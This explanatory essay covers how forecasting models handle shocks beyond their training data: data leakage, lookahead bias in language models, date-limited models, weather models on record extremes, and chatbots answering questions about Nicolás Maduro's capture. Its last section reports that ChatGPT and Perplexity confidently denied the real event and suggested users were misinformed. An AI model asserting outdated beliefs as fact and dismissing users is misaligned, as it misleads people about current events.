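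Meyer and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration by Rodrigo and Ortiz, who withheld all data on metro journeys in Madrid and trained a model on bus, train and road traffic. The average error on metro journeys was 439 when the training data stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when the bus, train and road data continued through it.

Nearly all the training series in Madrid were closely related to the test series. To see whether leakage still occurs with more mixed data, Meyer and colleagues ran their own experiment on the 2020 crash. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices, and withheld the American S&P 500 for testing. In one version the stock data ended in December 2019, and in the other it continued through 2020. Until 1 May 2020, the average error was about 217 for the first version and 190 for the second. After that,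 it was about 108 for both.

About 1,600 leaked values among more than 205,000 gave a 12% improvement, mostly during the crash. The result is less certain than Meyer and colleagues suggest by calling it unambiguous. The version with leaked data did better in eight of ten runs with different random starting numbers, which would happen by chance about one time in eighteen. Meyer and colleagues also expect leakage to be worse in large commercial models, which can memorise more, but note that nobody knows how much leakage is typical.

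Both forms of leakage are possible in the New Zealand study. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been trained on series from the same field. Even if New Zealand's figures were absent, other countries' growth rates would have contained the same plunge and the same rebound a year later. Moirai may have treated the lockdown as a passing event because it had learned from many earlier shocks, which would help in the next crisis, or because it had learned how 2020 went elsewhere, which would not.

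Moirai's results on New Zealand's quarterly growth are also suspicious. From 2009 to 2019, the middle-sized Moirai had a typical error of 0.27 points, while two models from the country's central bank had 0.49 and 0.63, even though the bank's models use hundreds of economic indicators and Moirai used only past growth. Leakage could explain this, and so could data revisions, since statisticians revise growth rates after publishing them and the bank made its forecasts from the data available at the time. The difference between Moirai and the bank's models was also not statistically significant, so it might be chance.

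The Stanford hospital study is much less likely to be affected by leakage, because the team trained its general model on records that ended before the test period and removed the test patients from the training data. This makes it the fairest comparison on pandemic data, but its model is also the least general of the models. The most impressive results come from models whose training is hardest to check.

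### What language models remember

Language models make the problem worse because they learn from text, and journalists wrote a great deal about how 2020 turned out. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured this directly in Llama 3.3, a Meta model with training data ending in December 2023. They gave it a company's name and a date and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The prompt contained no news, so anything beyond a guess had to come from memory.

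On 28 July 2020, the American government announced a loan of $765 million to Kodak, the camera company, to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. The next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Given only the company's name and the date, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". It also assigned a 97% probability to Amazon having increased its investment in the third quarter of 2020, which is correct.

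Gao and colleagues call the total probability of "up" and "down" the *lookahead propensity*, $L$. It measures how much probability the model puts on a definite answer, right or wrong. On average, $L$ was well above zero for dates within the training period and fell to almost nothing right after the *training cutoff*, the date the training data ends. For later dates, a chat assistant has the opposite problem of having too little information about the present.

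They then checked whether these memories affect forecasts. The model read a news headline and gave a forecast $\hat\mu$ for the company's share price, and the researchers compared this with the actual return $Y$ on the next day:

$$Y=a+b\,\hat\mu+c\,L+d\,(\hat\mu\times L)+\text{error}.$$

If $d$ is positive, the forecasts work better on days the model seems to remember. It was clearly positive for dates within the training period. A forecast one step more favourable went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher, and one standard deviation more recall added another 0.067 points, about a third as much.

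The extra effect disappeared for 2024, after the cutoff. This fits the explanation but is weaker support than it seems, because $L$ is close to zero for nearly every company, which leaves little variation for estimating $d$. Famous days may also be both easier to remember and easier to predict, since a huge loan is obviously good news for a small company. The Kodak answer is harder to explain this way, because that prompt contained no headline to interpret.

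### Models that stop at a date

The most reliable way to keep a model from learning about later events is to train it only on older text. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve language models this way, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 100 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). The researchers selected web pages by the date an archive copied them, so a page copied in 2019 can't describe the lockdowns of 2020.

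The later stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, could have let newer knowledge back in, because developers often train on answers written by recent language models. Yan and colleagues used a recent model to write questions and answers, but limited it to words from the source page and common connecting words such as pronouns. A program rejected every pair that broke this rule.

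The paper checked the cutoffs by measuring how well each model predicted the wording of company headlines from different years. The 2020 model's predictions got steadily worse for headlines published after 2020. The other models showed the same pattern around their own cutoffs.

These models can be used to measure leakage. For each of more than 61,000 headlines from 2014 to 2024, the researchers asked the model from the year before it was published whether the news was good or bad for the share price. A rating one standard deviation more favourable was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, including those from years it had already read about, the figure was 0.330 points. Leakage therefore raised the apparent effect by about a sixth. In PIT, a similar series of larger models from another group, the increase was about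 a tenth.

Some of this gain might come from better training text rather than knowledge of the future, because the 2024 model also did slightly better than the 2013 one on general language tests. Yan and colleagues think better text is unlikely to explain the gain. Most of the predictive power remained without leakage, which is encouraging for language models in finance. But judging whether a headline sounds good takes little recall. Predicting what will happen to Kodak tomorrow, or to toilet paper in March 2020, can draw on much more recall, so leakage could account for far more of the result.

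### An experiment that would settle it

Meyer and colleagues propose two rules for a fair test. Developers may train on whatever they like, but testers must use series that could not have been in anyone's training data. Every test value must also come after the latest date in any compared model's training data. For the shock of 2020, the second rule excludes any model trained on data from 2020 or later, so somebody would have to train new general forecasters on data that end in December 2019. The computing required looks manageable, since Yan and colleagues needed about 2,000 hours on a graphics processor for each round of training, and the largest Moirai has a quarter as many parameters as their models.

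The researchers could train the new forecasters in several sizes and on datasets that differ in variety but end on the same date. That would separate the effects of size and variety from that of fresher data, which the Stanford experiment could not do. The narrow models should include good ones, such as the Kalman filter and the weighted mixture that worked best on French electricity. Both kinds of model would get the same recent data as the crisis unfolded, in its first published form. The results should cover many kinds of series and include both the error and the ratio.

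The timing of any advantage would help show whether it came from faster adaptation or from leakage. A forecaster could not have predicted the first day of lockdown from past electricity-demand data, so a general model that uses only those data should do no better than a good narrow one that day. If it adapts faster, its advantage should grow over the following days and weeks. Leakage produces the reverse pattern, as in the stock-market experiment, where the leaked model was ahead during the crash and level afterwards. A large lead on the first day would therefore be a reason to recheck the training data.

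Models that can read have a legitimate way to do better even on the first day. A language model could in principle have learned from newspapers what the French researchers learned from Italian demand. To test this, researchers could give the 2019 version of DatedGPT the news from February and March 2020 and ask it to predict French electricity demand. Good predictions would be strong evidence for general models, but a failure would be little evidence about the best current systems, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters is small and weak by their standards.

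Pandemic data can't fairly test the best current systems, because their training data covers 2020 at length. A fair test requires a shock that comes after their training. Organisations could prepare by keeping fixed copies of today's general and narrow models and storing their daily forecasts. They would then have a fair record of how both performed from the first day of the next shock, without having to guess its cause in advance.

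## Can a learned model predict an event beyond its training data?

Pandemic data can't show how much earlier shocks in the training data helped the general forecasting models, because nobody removed those shocks and retrained the models. Weather researchers have run this test by removing storms from the training data. They can also compare the results with physics-based forecasts, which people who forecast shopping or hospital admissions don't have.

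### Two kinds of weather forecast

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in every cell of a grid covering the atmosphere. A computer uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how each cell changes over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast day. The leading system of this kind belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues point out in *Beyond the record* (2026) that its equations have no special boundary at a historical record. They apply to a wind stronger than any ever measured just as they do to a breeze. However, the system also needs rougher formulas for processes smaller than a cell, such as the formation of raindrops.

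A learned forecast replaces the equations with a neural network $M$, which turns the state of the atmosphere $x(t)$ into the state a short time later:

$$x(t+\Delta t)=M(x(t),\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\Delta t$ is usually six hours, so feeding each output back in as the next input gives a five-day forecast after twenty steps. These models run far faster than physics-based models and now often beat them on average. They learn mostly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from old observations and a physics model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that they generally also get their starting conditions from physics-based systems. The comparison is therefore between calculating with the laws of physics and learning from data that already roughly obey them.

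### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested FourCastNet, a learned model from the chipmaker Nvidia. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the records contain no example. To create one artificially, the team deleted from the 1979–2015 training data every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones in categories 3 to 5 of the five-step hurricane scale. Because the deletion also shrank the data by a quarter, the team trained a control version on data that had lost a random quarter instead and kept the strong storms. They trained every version five times from different random starting numbers and tested them on 20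 category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

Hurricane Lee, in 2023, strengthened by 85 miles an hour in a single day. The version with complete data and the control forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts reached category 5 pressure, below 970 hectopascals. The version without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, and the forecast pressure never fell below 980 hectopascals. Results for the other storms were similar. Even when the forecast started from a storm stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range in that data.

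Somebody relying on that forecast would have prepared for a moderate category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong. The usual scores would not have revealed the problem, because all the versions did about equally well on global weather, on weak cyclones and on the paths of strong ones. Similarly, two face-recognition algorithms with the same score on bare faces had performed differently on masked ones.

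The team then removed strong storms from only one ocean at a time. A version trained without strong storms in the Western Pacific still forecast that every category 5 storm there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 it did about as well as the version trained on the complete data. The version trained without strong North Atlantic storms did much better in the Atlantic than the one trained with no strong tropical storms at all. So strong storms in one ocean helped the model forecast strong storms in another, though less than local examples would have.

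Strong winter storms outside the tropics did not help, although every version of the training data contained plenty of them, with central pressures as low as a category 5 cyclone's. The examples of low pressure had to come from tropical cyclones. Winter storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and pressure and wind are related differently in the two.

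It would be natural to conclude that the successful versions had learned the physics of cyclones, but one check suggests otherwise. Away from the surface, the pressure pulling air towards the centre of a cyclone nearly balances the forces that push it outwards:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV.$$

$Z$ is the height at which the air has a given pressure, $r$ is the distance from the centre, $V$ is the wind speed, $g$ is gravity and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5, the source of the training data, follow this law closely, but the forecasts did not follow it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The version trained on complete data predicted strong cyclones well, yet it followed the law hardly better than the version trained without strong storms.

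Sun and colleagues tested one model and one type of event, partly because each of the 25 training runs took about a week on four graphics processors. They expect other learned models to have the same limitation because these learn in much the same way, but they have not tested this. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) offers a possible counterexample. Its model, StormGen, was trained without 96 of the longest and most intense storms, including Hurricane Harvey, yet generated storms in the withheld range. However, the researchers gave StormGen the opening rainfall of each storm and set it to produce an extreme one. Generating a plausible extreme storm on request is easier than forecasting that one will arrive on a particular day.

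### Dubai's rain

In April 2024, the desert city of Dubai flooded. An average of 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours across a 100-by-100-kilometre box around the city, while the highest such average in the region's training data was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined three learned models' forecasts of the event. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both forecast a peak of more than 50 millimetres. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still forecast more than 40.

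The study distinguishes two ways a model could predict an event beyond its training data. *Extrapolation* means predicting an event stronger than any in the training data by learning from weaker ones, such as Dubai's earlier showers. *Translocation* means predicting an event in one region by learning from similar events, at least as strong, in another. Translocation can succeed for a regional gray swan, which is unprecedented only in its own region. A global gray swan is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the data, so the model can only extrapolate.

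Dubai's storm was a regional gray swan. The southerly wind and the humidity were each within their past local range, and only their combination was new there. The training data included many storms elsewhere in the same belt of the Northern Hemisphere with the same mechanism and at least as much rain, up to 126 millimetres in 12 hours.

To test whether GraphCast had used those storms, Sun and colleagues trained it further on data altered so that no similar storm outside the Dubai area brought more than 30 millimetres of rain. They left Dubai's own history unchanged. The rainfall forecast for the 2024 storm fell to just over 30 millimetres, while the wind and pressure forecasts remained good and global accuracy hardly changed.

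This is strong evidence that GraphCast applies in Dubai what it learns elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast could not have extrapolated, because the altered data contained powerful storms with falsely light rain. A model that applies lessons across regions would apply that false pattern in Dubai too. The evidence against extrapolation therefore comes mainly from the cyclone experiment, where the team deleted the strong storms without falsifying any data.

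Pedram Hassanzadeh, who worked on both studies, told Smart Cities Dive (2026) that the models can forecast an event with no precedent in one region if it "occurred once in a while in another region". The University of Chicago's account of the Dubai work is titled *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* (Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, 2026), and a longer version of the title ends "by Learning from Other Regions". A reader who sees only the shorter title could easily mistake the result for extrapolation.

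### Thousands of broken records

The Dubai storm is a single case. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which temperature or wind on land broke the local record since 1979 for that calendar month. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A large heatwave counted once for every grid cell and hour it affected. They compared three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physics-based forecast.

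Most of the learned models were more accurate than HRES over all days, but HRES was more accurate than all of them on the records at almost every forecast range, most clearly in the first few days. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the previous record was broken. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Sebastian Engelke, one of the team, told Carbon Brief in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that AI models are "relatively constrained to the range of this dataset".

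### What an average leaves out

There is another explanation for mild forecasts, which has nothing to do with the range of the training data. All three learned models produced a single forecast. GraphCast's training penalised the square of its error, while the training of Pangu-Weather and FuXi penalised the error's absolute size. Squared error is the simpler case to start with. Suppose the local record is 40 °C and, given everything anyone can know five days ahead, there is an 80% chance of 38 °C and a 20% chance of 43 °C. Forecasting 38 gives an average squared error of $0.2\times 5^2=5$, and forecasting 43 gives $0.8\times 5^2=20$. The best single number by this measure is the average of the possible outcomes, 39, with an error of

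$$0.8\times 1^2+0.2\times 4^2=4.$$

A model trained perfectly on squared error would therefore forecast 39 °C every time this situation arose. It would never forecast a record, although one occurs on a fifth of such days, and on those days its forecast would be four degrees too low. A model trained on absolute error wouldn't forecast the record either, because its best forecast is the median outcome, which here is 38 °C. A single forecast temperature can't convey the 20% chance of a record, which is the useful information.

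Averaging also produces errors that grow with the size of the record. Let daily temperatures average 30 °C, with a variance of 12 that the forecaster can predict and another 4 that nobody can, both following the usual bell curve. On days that turn out to reach $y$ degrees, a perfect average forecast will typically be

$$30+\frac{12}{12+4}\,(y-30).$$

In this example, the forecast is 37.5 °C on days that reach 40 °C and 40.5 °C on days that reach 44 °C, so the shortfall grows from 2.5 to 3.5 degrees. Each extra degree of heat adds a quarter of a degree to the error, whereas under a hard cap it would add a full degree. The median of a bell curve equals its average, so a perfect median forecast would fall short by the same amounts. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found are therefore not enough to establish a cap. That would require comparing the slope of those errors with the amount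 of uncertainty in a forecast at that range.

The same smoothing affected the Dubai forecasts. FuXi, which was trained to forecast much further ahead than GraphCast, predicted only about 25 millimetres of rain five days ahead. One day ahead, with a narrower range of possible outcomes to average over, it predicted 44 millimetres, well above the local maximum of 33 in its training data.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the comparison with HRES was unfair because HRES calculates one possible future in full, so its forecast can contain a record where an average would not. This is a good explanation for why HRES predicted about the right number of records while the learned models predicted too few.

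It does not explain why HRES was closer on the days when records fell. In the example above, a perfect single run would show 43 °C a fifth of the time, whatever the actual outcome. On days that did reach 43 °C, it would therefore still average 39 °C, and its mean squared error would be 20, against 16 for a forecast that always gives 39 °C. So HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information about the next few days, a tendency to run hot, or being scored against data that favoured it. Zhang and colleagues checked two of the possible objections. HRES still did better when they selected days on which the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the record, and when they scored operational versions of two learned models against ECMWF's own analyses. But Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the dataset used as the truth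 could reverse the ranking.

### Judging the probabilities

Newer learned models produce an *ensemble*, a set of perhaps 50 different forecasts whose spread represents the uncertainty. If ten of the 50 exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. Wessel and colleagues compared two of these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using temperatures over land in 2022. The two were Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of DeepMind's GenCast. The comparison also included the physics ensemble after a statistical correction of the kind weather services routinely make before issuing a forecast, which uses past errors to shift the ensemble's average and adjust its spread.

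| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records observed for each one forecast | Improvement in probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The ranges in the first column of figures cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, and the other columns are for three days ahead. The raw physics ensemble missed about four records in ten completely. Most of these misses came from a spread of forecasts that was too narrow and, on the warm side, too low, since a simple correction reduced them to the level of the learned models. But the correction overshot, and only 72 records occurred for every 100 expected from the corrected forecasts. The last column uses the *Brier score*, which accounts for both faults. It is the squared difference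 between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't. The learned models scored better than both the raw and the corrected physics ensembles.

A record here is a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for one grid cell, in one calendar month, at one hour of the day, so an unusually mild January night can count. The two standard reconstructions of the weather often differ on which cases qualify. ERA5 contains 622,799 such records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analyses contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The main results use the operational analyses. When forecasts were scored against ERA5 instead, the raw physics ensemble sometimes did better than the same learned models, particularly at night.

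Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The learned models again did better, but by a smaller margin. Between 50% and 52% of station records were hotter than every member of a learned ensemble, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. The learned ensembles probably missed so many records in part because a grid cell covers hundreds of square kilometres, while a thermometer measures the temperature at one spot.

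The study provides little evidence about extrapolation, as Wessel and colleagues acknowledge. WeatherNext 2 may even have been trained on local temperatures above some of these records, since the version that produced its archived 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues removed this problem by defining records against the whole period from 1979 to 2021. They tested four learned ensembles on a coarser grid and raised the threshold step by step beyond the old record. The learned models beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold at almost every step when measured against ERA5. Their lead on heat grew as the threshold moved further past the record, partly because the physics ensemble predicted too many very large records. Their lead on wind shrank.

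Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to face similar limits because they learn from the same history, and Physics World (2026) reports that Zhang and Engelke are now testing this. For heat, the two later studies count against that expectation so far. They don't contradict the cyclone experiment, though, because both studied heat that broke local records. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) notes that an event without precedent in one place may have many precedents in a global training set. An afternoon that breaks London's July record would be unremarkable in southern Spain. Translocation, in which a model applies what it learned in one region to another, could account for much of the learned models' success with heat, but nobody has yet tested this by retraining them without data from the hot places.

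### Where a storm goes and how strong it gets

Cyclones are a harder test for ensembles than warm afternoons. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on 178 storms. For storms in 2025, they used FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. In about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, FGN gave the storm's true position a higher probability than the physics ensemble did. It also located the strongest winds more accurately. But its peak winds were too weak, as were GenCast's. The physics ensemble's were within 10% of the reference on average. The learned ensembles' estimates of their own uncertainty were also still inaccurate.

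This split fits the earlier experiment. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone occur all the time, so the training data contain many examples, and even the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms got the paths right. Extreme winds near the centre are rare, and ERA5 underestimates them. FGN's developers had trained it further on ECMWF's operational analyses, which have stronger winds, but its storms stayed close in strength to those in ERA5.

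A better record of past storms seems to help more. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a related system trained on both atmospheric data and a dedicated database of cyclones. The system forecasts intensity better than a specialised physics-based model, even though its input grid is far coarser. The improvement shows how much a learned model can gain from data that record extremes properly, but it is not evidence that the model can extrapolate. Another approach is to combine learned and physics-based models, using each for what it does best. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes a case in which a regional physics model gave useful warnings of 400 millimetres of rain in North China up to 8.5 days ahead, instead of three, when a learned model supplied the weather at the region's borders.

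### From storms to lockdowns

Whether the lockdowns of 2020 were a regional or a global gray swan depends on the date. At the start of the year, no modern dataset contained a whole country with its offices and shops closed for weeks. The data included only partial precedents, such as French Saturdays, mask-wearing in Asian cities, and customers emptying shelves before a hurricane. By mid-March, data from Italy's lockdown was also available. The correction that French researchers derived from Italian electricity demand was a case of translocation, and it helped in the first days. The general forecasters' low errors on New Zealand's economy may also have reflected translocation, if those forecasters had learned from earlier slumps elsewhere and not from 2020 itself. A narrow model trained on one company's records could not have used any foreign example.

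The Italian correction later made the French forecasts worse, which points to the main difference between forecasting electricity demand and forecasting weather. Cyclones in the Pacific and the Atlantic follow the same laws, and will still follow them next year. How quickly electricity demand recovers after a lockdown depends on when a government reopens the factories and whether people feel safe enough to go back, and Italy and France differed in both. A strike, a banking crisis and an epidemic can each cut a country's output by the same amount and have quite different recoveries. A winter storm and a hurricane can likewise have the same central pressure, but meteorologists know which one they are looking at, whereas in March 2020 nobody could be sure which past slump, if any, the new one resembled.

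Forecasters of human behaviour also have no equivalent of HRES to fall back on. Epidemiologists have equations, but the early data weren't enough to determine the most important numbers in them. Economists can try to model how people make decisions, as Lucas urged, but no law guaranteed that people would keep deciding as they had in 2019 under rules nobody had lived with.

The argument about averages applies more directly. Suppose that in late February 2020 a grid operator saw a 10% chance of a lockdown that would cut demand by 15%. The average forecast would be 1.5% below normal, which would be wrong whether or not the lockdown happened. A separate estimate for each case would have let the operator prepare for both. But producing those estimates requires a person or model to include a lockdown among the possibilities.

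The cyclone experiment could be repeated with economic data. Researchers could train one version of a general forecaster on records without any severe slumps, and another on records that include severe slumps in every country except the one used for testing. They would then test both on a severe slump in that country. If the second version did much better, varied training would have helped through translocation, by letting the model apply what it learned from slumps in other countries. The value of that training in the next crisis would then depend on whether something similar had happened before. Deciding which slumps count as similar would be hard, because economists have no criterion as clear as the relation between pressure and wind.

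## How do language models and agents handle a world that has changed since training?

A forecaster that has never learned from a similar event might still cope with a crisis if it can find out what is happening. The French electricity model of March 2020 could get information about office closures only through the fall in demand or from an engineer. An assistant such as ChatGPT can read the news on the morning it is published, and an agent can also experiment to find out how its surroundings have changed.

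A language model assigns a probability $p(w\mid c;\theta)$ to each possible next word $w$, where $c$ is the *context*, meaning all the text available to the model at that moment, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, or weights. Training fixes $\theta$, so the parameters contain no information about events after the training cutoff. Three methods can bring the model up to date without waiting for a new one. Somebody can add the new information to $c$, the system can search the web or use another tool and add the results to $c$ itself, or engineers can keep adjusting $\theta$ as new text arrives.

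Adding text to a model's context can correct an outdated fact within seconds, but only for that conversation and only if somebody thinks to supply it. With search, nobody has to supply the text, provided that the system runs a search and somebody has published the answer. Updating the model's weights affects every later conversation, even if nobody mentions that anything has changed, but it takes longer and can damage the model's existing knowledge.

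### Larger models went out of date too

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how fast language models go out of date. They trained a model with 287 million parameters on text up to September 2017 and tested it on news articles and scientific abstracts from 2018 and 2019. A control model learned from the same amount of text, some of it from those two years, though not from the test documents. The measure was *perplexity*,

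$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid c_i;\theta)\right),$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_N$ are the words of the test text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

The older model's perplexity was 6% higher than the control's on one collection of news, 16% higher on a larger one and 8% higher on the abstracts. The gap was wider on later text and grew fastest for names and numbers. Lazaridou and colleagues then trained a model with 60% more parameters. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower, but it went out of date at the same rate, and on text from late 2019 the smaller model with recent training data had lower perplexity.

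A 60% increase in size is small compared with how much language models have grown since then, so the experiment can't show that today's models decline equally fast. But part of the result should hold at any size, because a model can't store the name of a minister who took office after its training data ended. When the researchers asked who held various government posts in 2019, models whose training data ended some years earlier were substantially less accurate.

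This handicap disappeared in another test, where each question came with a news article from 2009 that contained the answer. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained on text up to the end of 2009 both scored only 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Memory and forgetting

The same researchers looked at 287 words that had been rare or absent and became common in 2018 and 2019, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in an attack in England. The model's perplexity was 695 when one of these words first appeared in a document. It was 76 when the word was repeated while its first appearance was still in the model's memory, because the model could copy it. When the word was repeated after its first appearance had dropped out of memory, perplexity was 2,719. The three groups contain different words, so the figures don't isolate the effect of memory, but the benefit of the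 earlier text depended on the model still having it. The memory held 1,600 pieces of words. Current models can hold far more, but an agent that works for days can fill a large context too.

A model can also pick up a pattern from examples in its context. Han, Zhou and colleagues tried this in *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2023) as a substitute for retraining an OpenAI model that was too large for them to adjust. They gave the model example pictures from one setting, then asked about a picture from another. The general time-series forecasters rely on the same ability when they infer a new weekly pattern from a few recent weeks.

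For updating the weights, Lazaridou and colleagues let the model keep learning from the test text in order of date. After each new piece of text $z_t$, the parameters moved a small step in the direction that would have reduced the error on it:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_t;\theta_t).$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The Kalman filter for French electricity worked the same way but adjusted a few multipliers instead of millions of parameters. Perplexity on the new words fell from 110 to 66, while perplexity on all words in the same news collection fell only from 22.45 to 22.17. On scientific abstracts, perplexity fell from 23.07 to 20.98, below the control model's. Adjusting only 198,000 of the parameters worked nearly as well as adjusting all of them, so such updates can require little computation.

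But updating only slowed the model's decline on news, and it made the model worse at predicting older text, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Instacart wanted its model to forget February 2020, so it threw that data away. A general assistant has to know who the minister is now, who the last one was and how to solve a quadratic equation, so its developers can't let training on new text erase what it learned from older text.

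### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. There is no doubt that this happened, and three weeks later Sullivan (2026) reported on the weapons involved in the *Fortune* article *Trump says U.S. used 'discombobulator' weapon in Maduro raid*. The attack came well after the training cutoffs of the chatbots people were using that morning.

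A little before 9 a.m. on the American east coast, *Wired* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, a search service built on language models, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It used the free, default versions of the first three, as most people do, according to the magazine's account quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested that any such claims came from misinformation. Claude and Gemini got it right, as Gary Marcus confirms in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

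Claude's answer offers the clearest comparison between memory and search because it used both. According to *Wired*'s article, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude first said that neither event had happened as of January 2025, its training cutoff. It then ran a search, listed ten news sources and correctly summarized the morning's events. The search changed only the context, while the weights and the question stayed the same.

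*Wired* called the wrong answers expected behaviour because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff in September 2024. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blame inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching costs money and makes users wait, so companies use an automatic system to decide which questions need it, and they don't disclose how it works. Perplexity's spokesman told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud, so it devoted less computing to the answer.

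Both explanations are partly right. The cutoff made the model's memory wrong, and without a search, the error went uncorrected. The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of single answers to one question, which is too little to estimate how often such failures happen. By 5 January there was also far more coverage to find, and OpenAI may have changed its settings after the first reports.

A little arithmetic shows why a company might overlook them. If a system searches with probability $s$, is right with probability $r$ when it searches and with probability $m$ when it relies on memory, then

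$$P(\text{correct})=s\,r+(1-s)\,m.$$

Suppose a system searches on 30% of questions, with 95% accuracy, and answers the rest from memory. On ordinary questions, where memory is right 90% of the time, the system gets 91.5% right, and searching every time would add only 3.5 points. On events after the cutoff, memory is almost never right, and the system gets about 28.5% right. If one question in a hundred is about such an event, overall accuracy is still 90.9%, so anyone judging by the average would conclude that more searching was hardly worthwhile.

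The decision to search is also flawed because the system has to use old knowledge to judge whether that knowledge is still good enough. The question about Maduro named the event, but other questions give no sign that anything has changed. Somebody planning a trip in early March 2020 might have asked for the best museums in Milan, in the same words as a year before, with no hint that the city was about to shut down. Searching matters most when users are unaware of a change that the training data doesn't cover, but their questions then give the assistant the least reason to search.

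### When the question contradicts the memory

The question about Maduro was evidence that the event had happened, because people seldom ask why something happened if it didn't. ChatGPT and Perplexity gave that evidence very little weight. Some distrust may be justified, because people do ask about invented events, sometimes to see whether a chatbot will accept them, and a model that accepted every premise would be easy to mislead.

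Bayes' rule gives a way to balance the two. Let $E$ be the event and $Q$ the question about it. Then

$$\frac{P(E\mid Q)}{P(\text{not }E\mid Q)}=\frac{P(Q\mid E)}{P(Q\mid \text{not }E)}\times\frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not }E)}.$$

Suppose the model estimates from its training data a 1% chance that the United States would capture Maduro in the fifteen months after September 2024. Suppose also that one in 10,000 questions would ask why the capture happened if it had happened, and one in a million if it had not. The question is then 100 times as likely if the capture happened, so receiving it raises the odds of the capture from 1 to 99 to 100 to 99, or about even. At even odds, the model should search or, if it can't, say that the event may have come after its cutoff.

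These numbers are invented, but to deny the event firmly and remain 99% sure that nothing had happened, the model would have to assume that people are just as likely to ask why an event occurred when it hasn't as when it has. Claude's opening was more cautious because it gave a date for its knowledge. Perplexity's answer also mentioned "late 2025", but undid the caution by telling users they had probably been misled.

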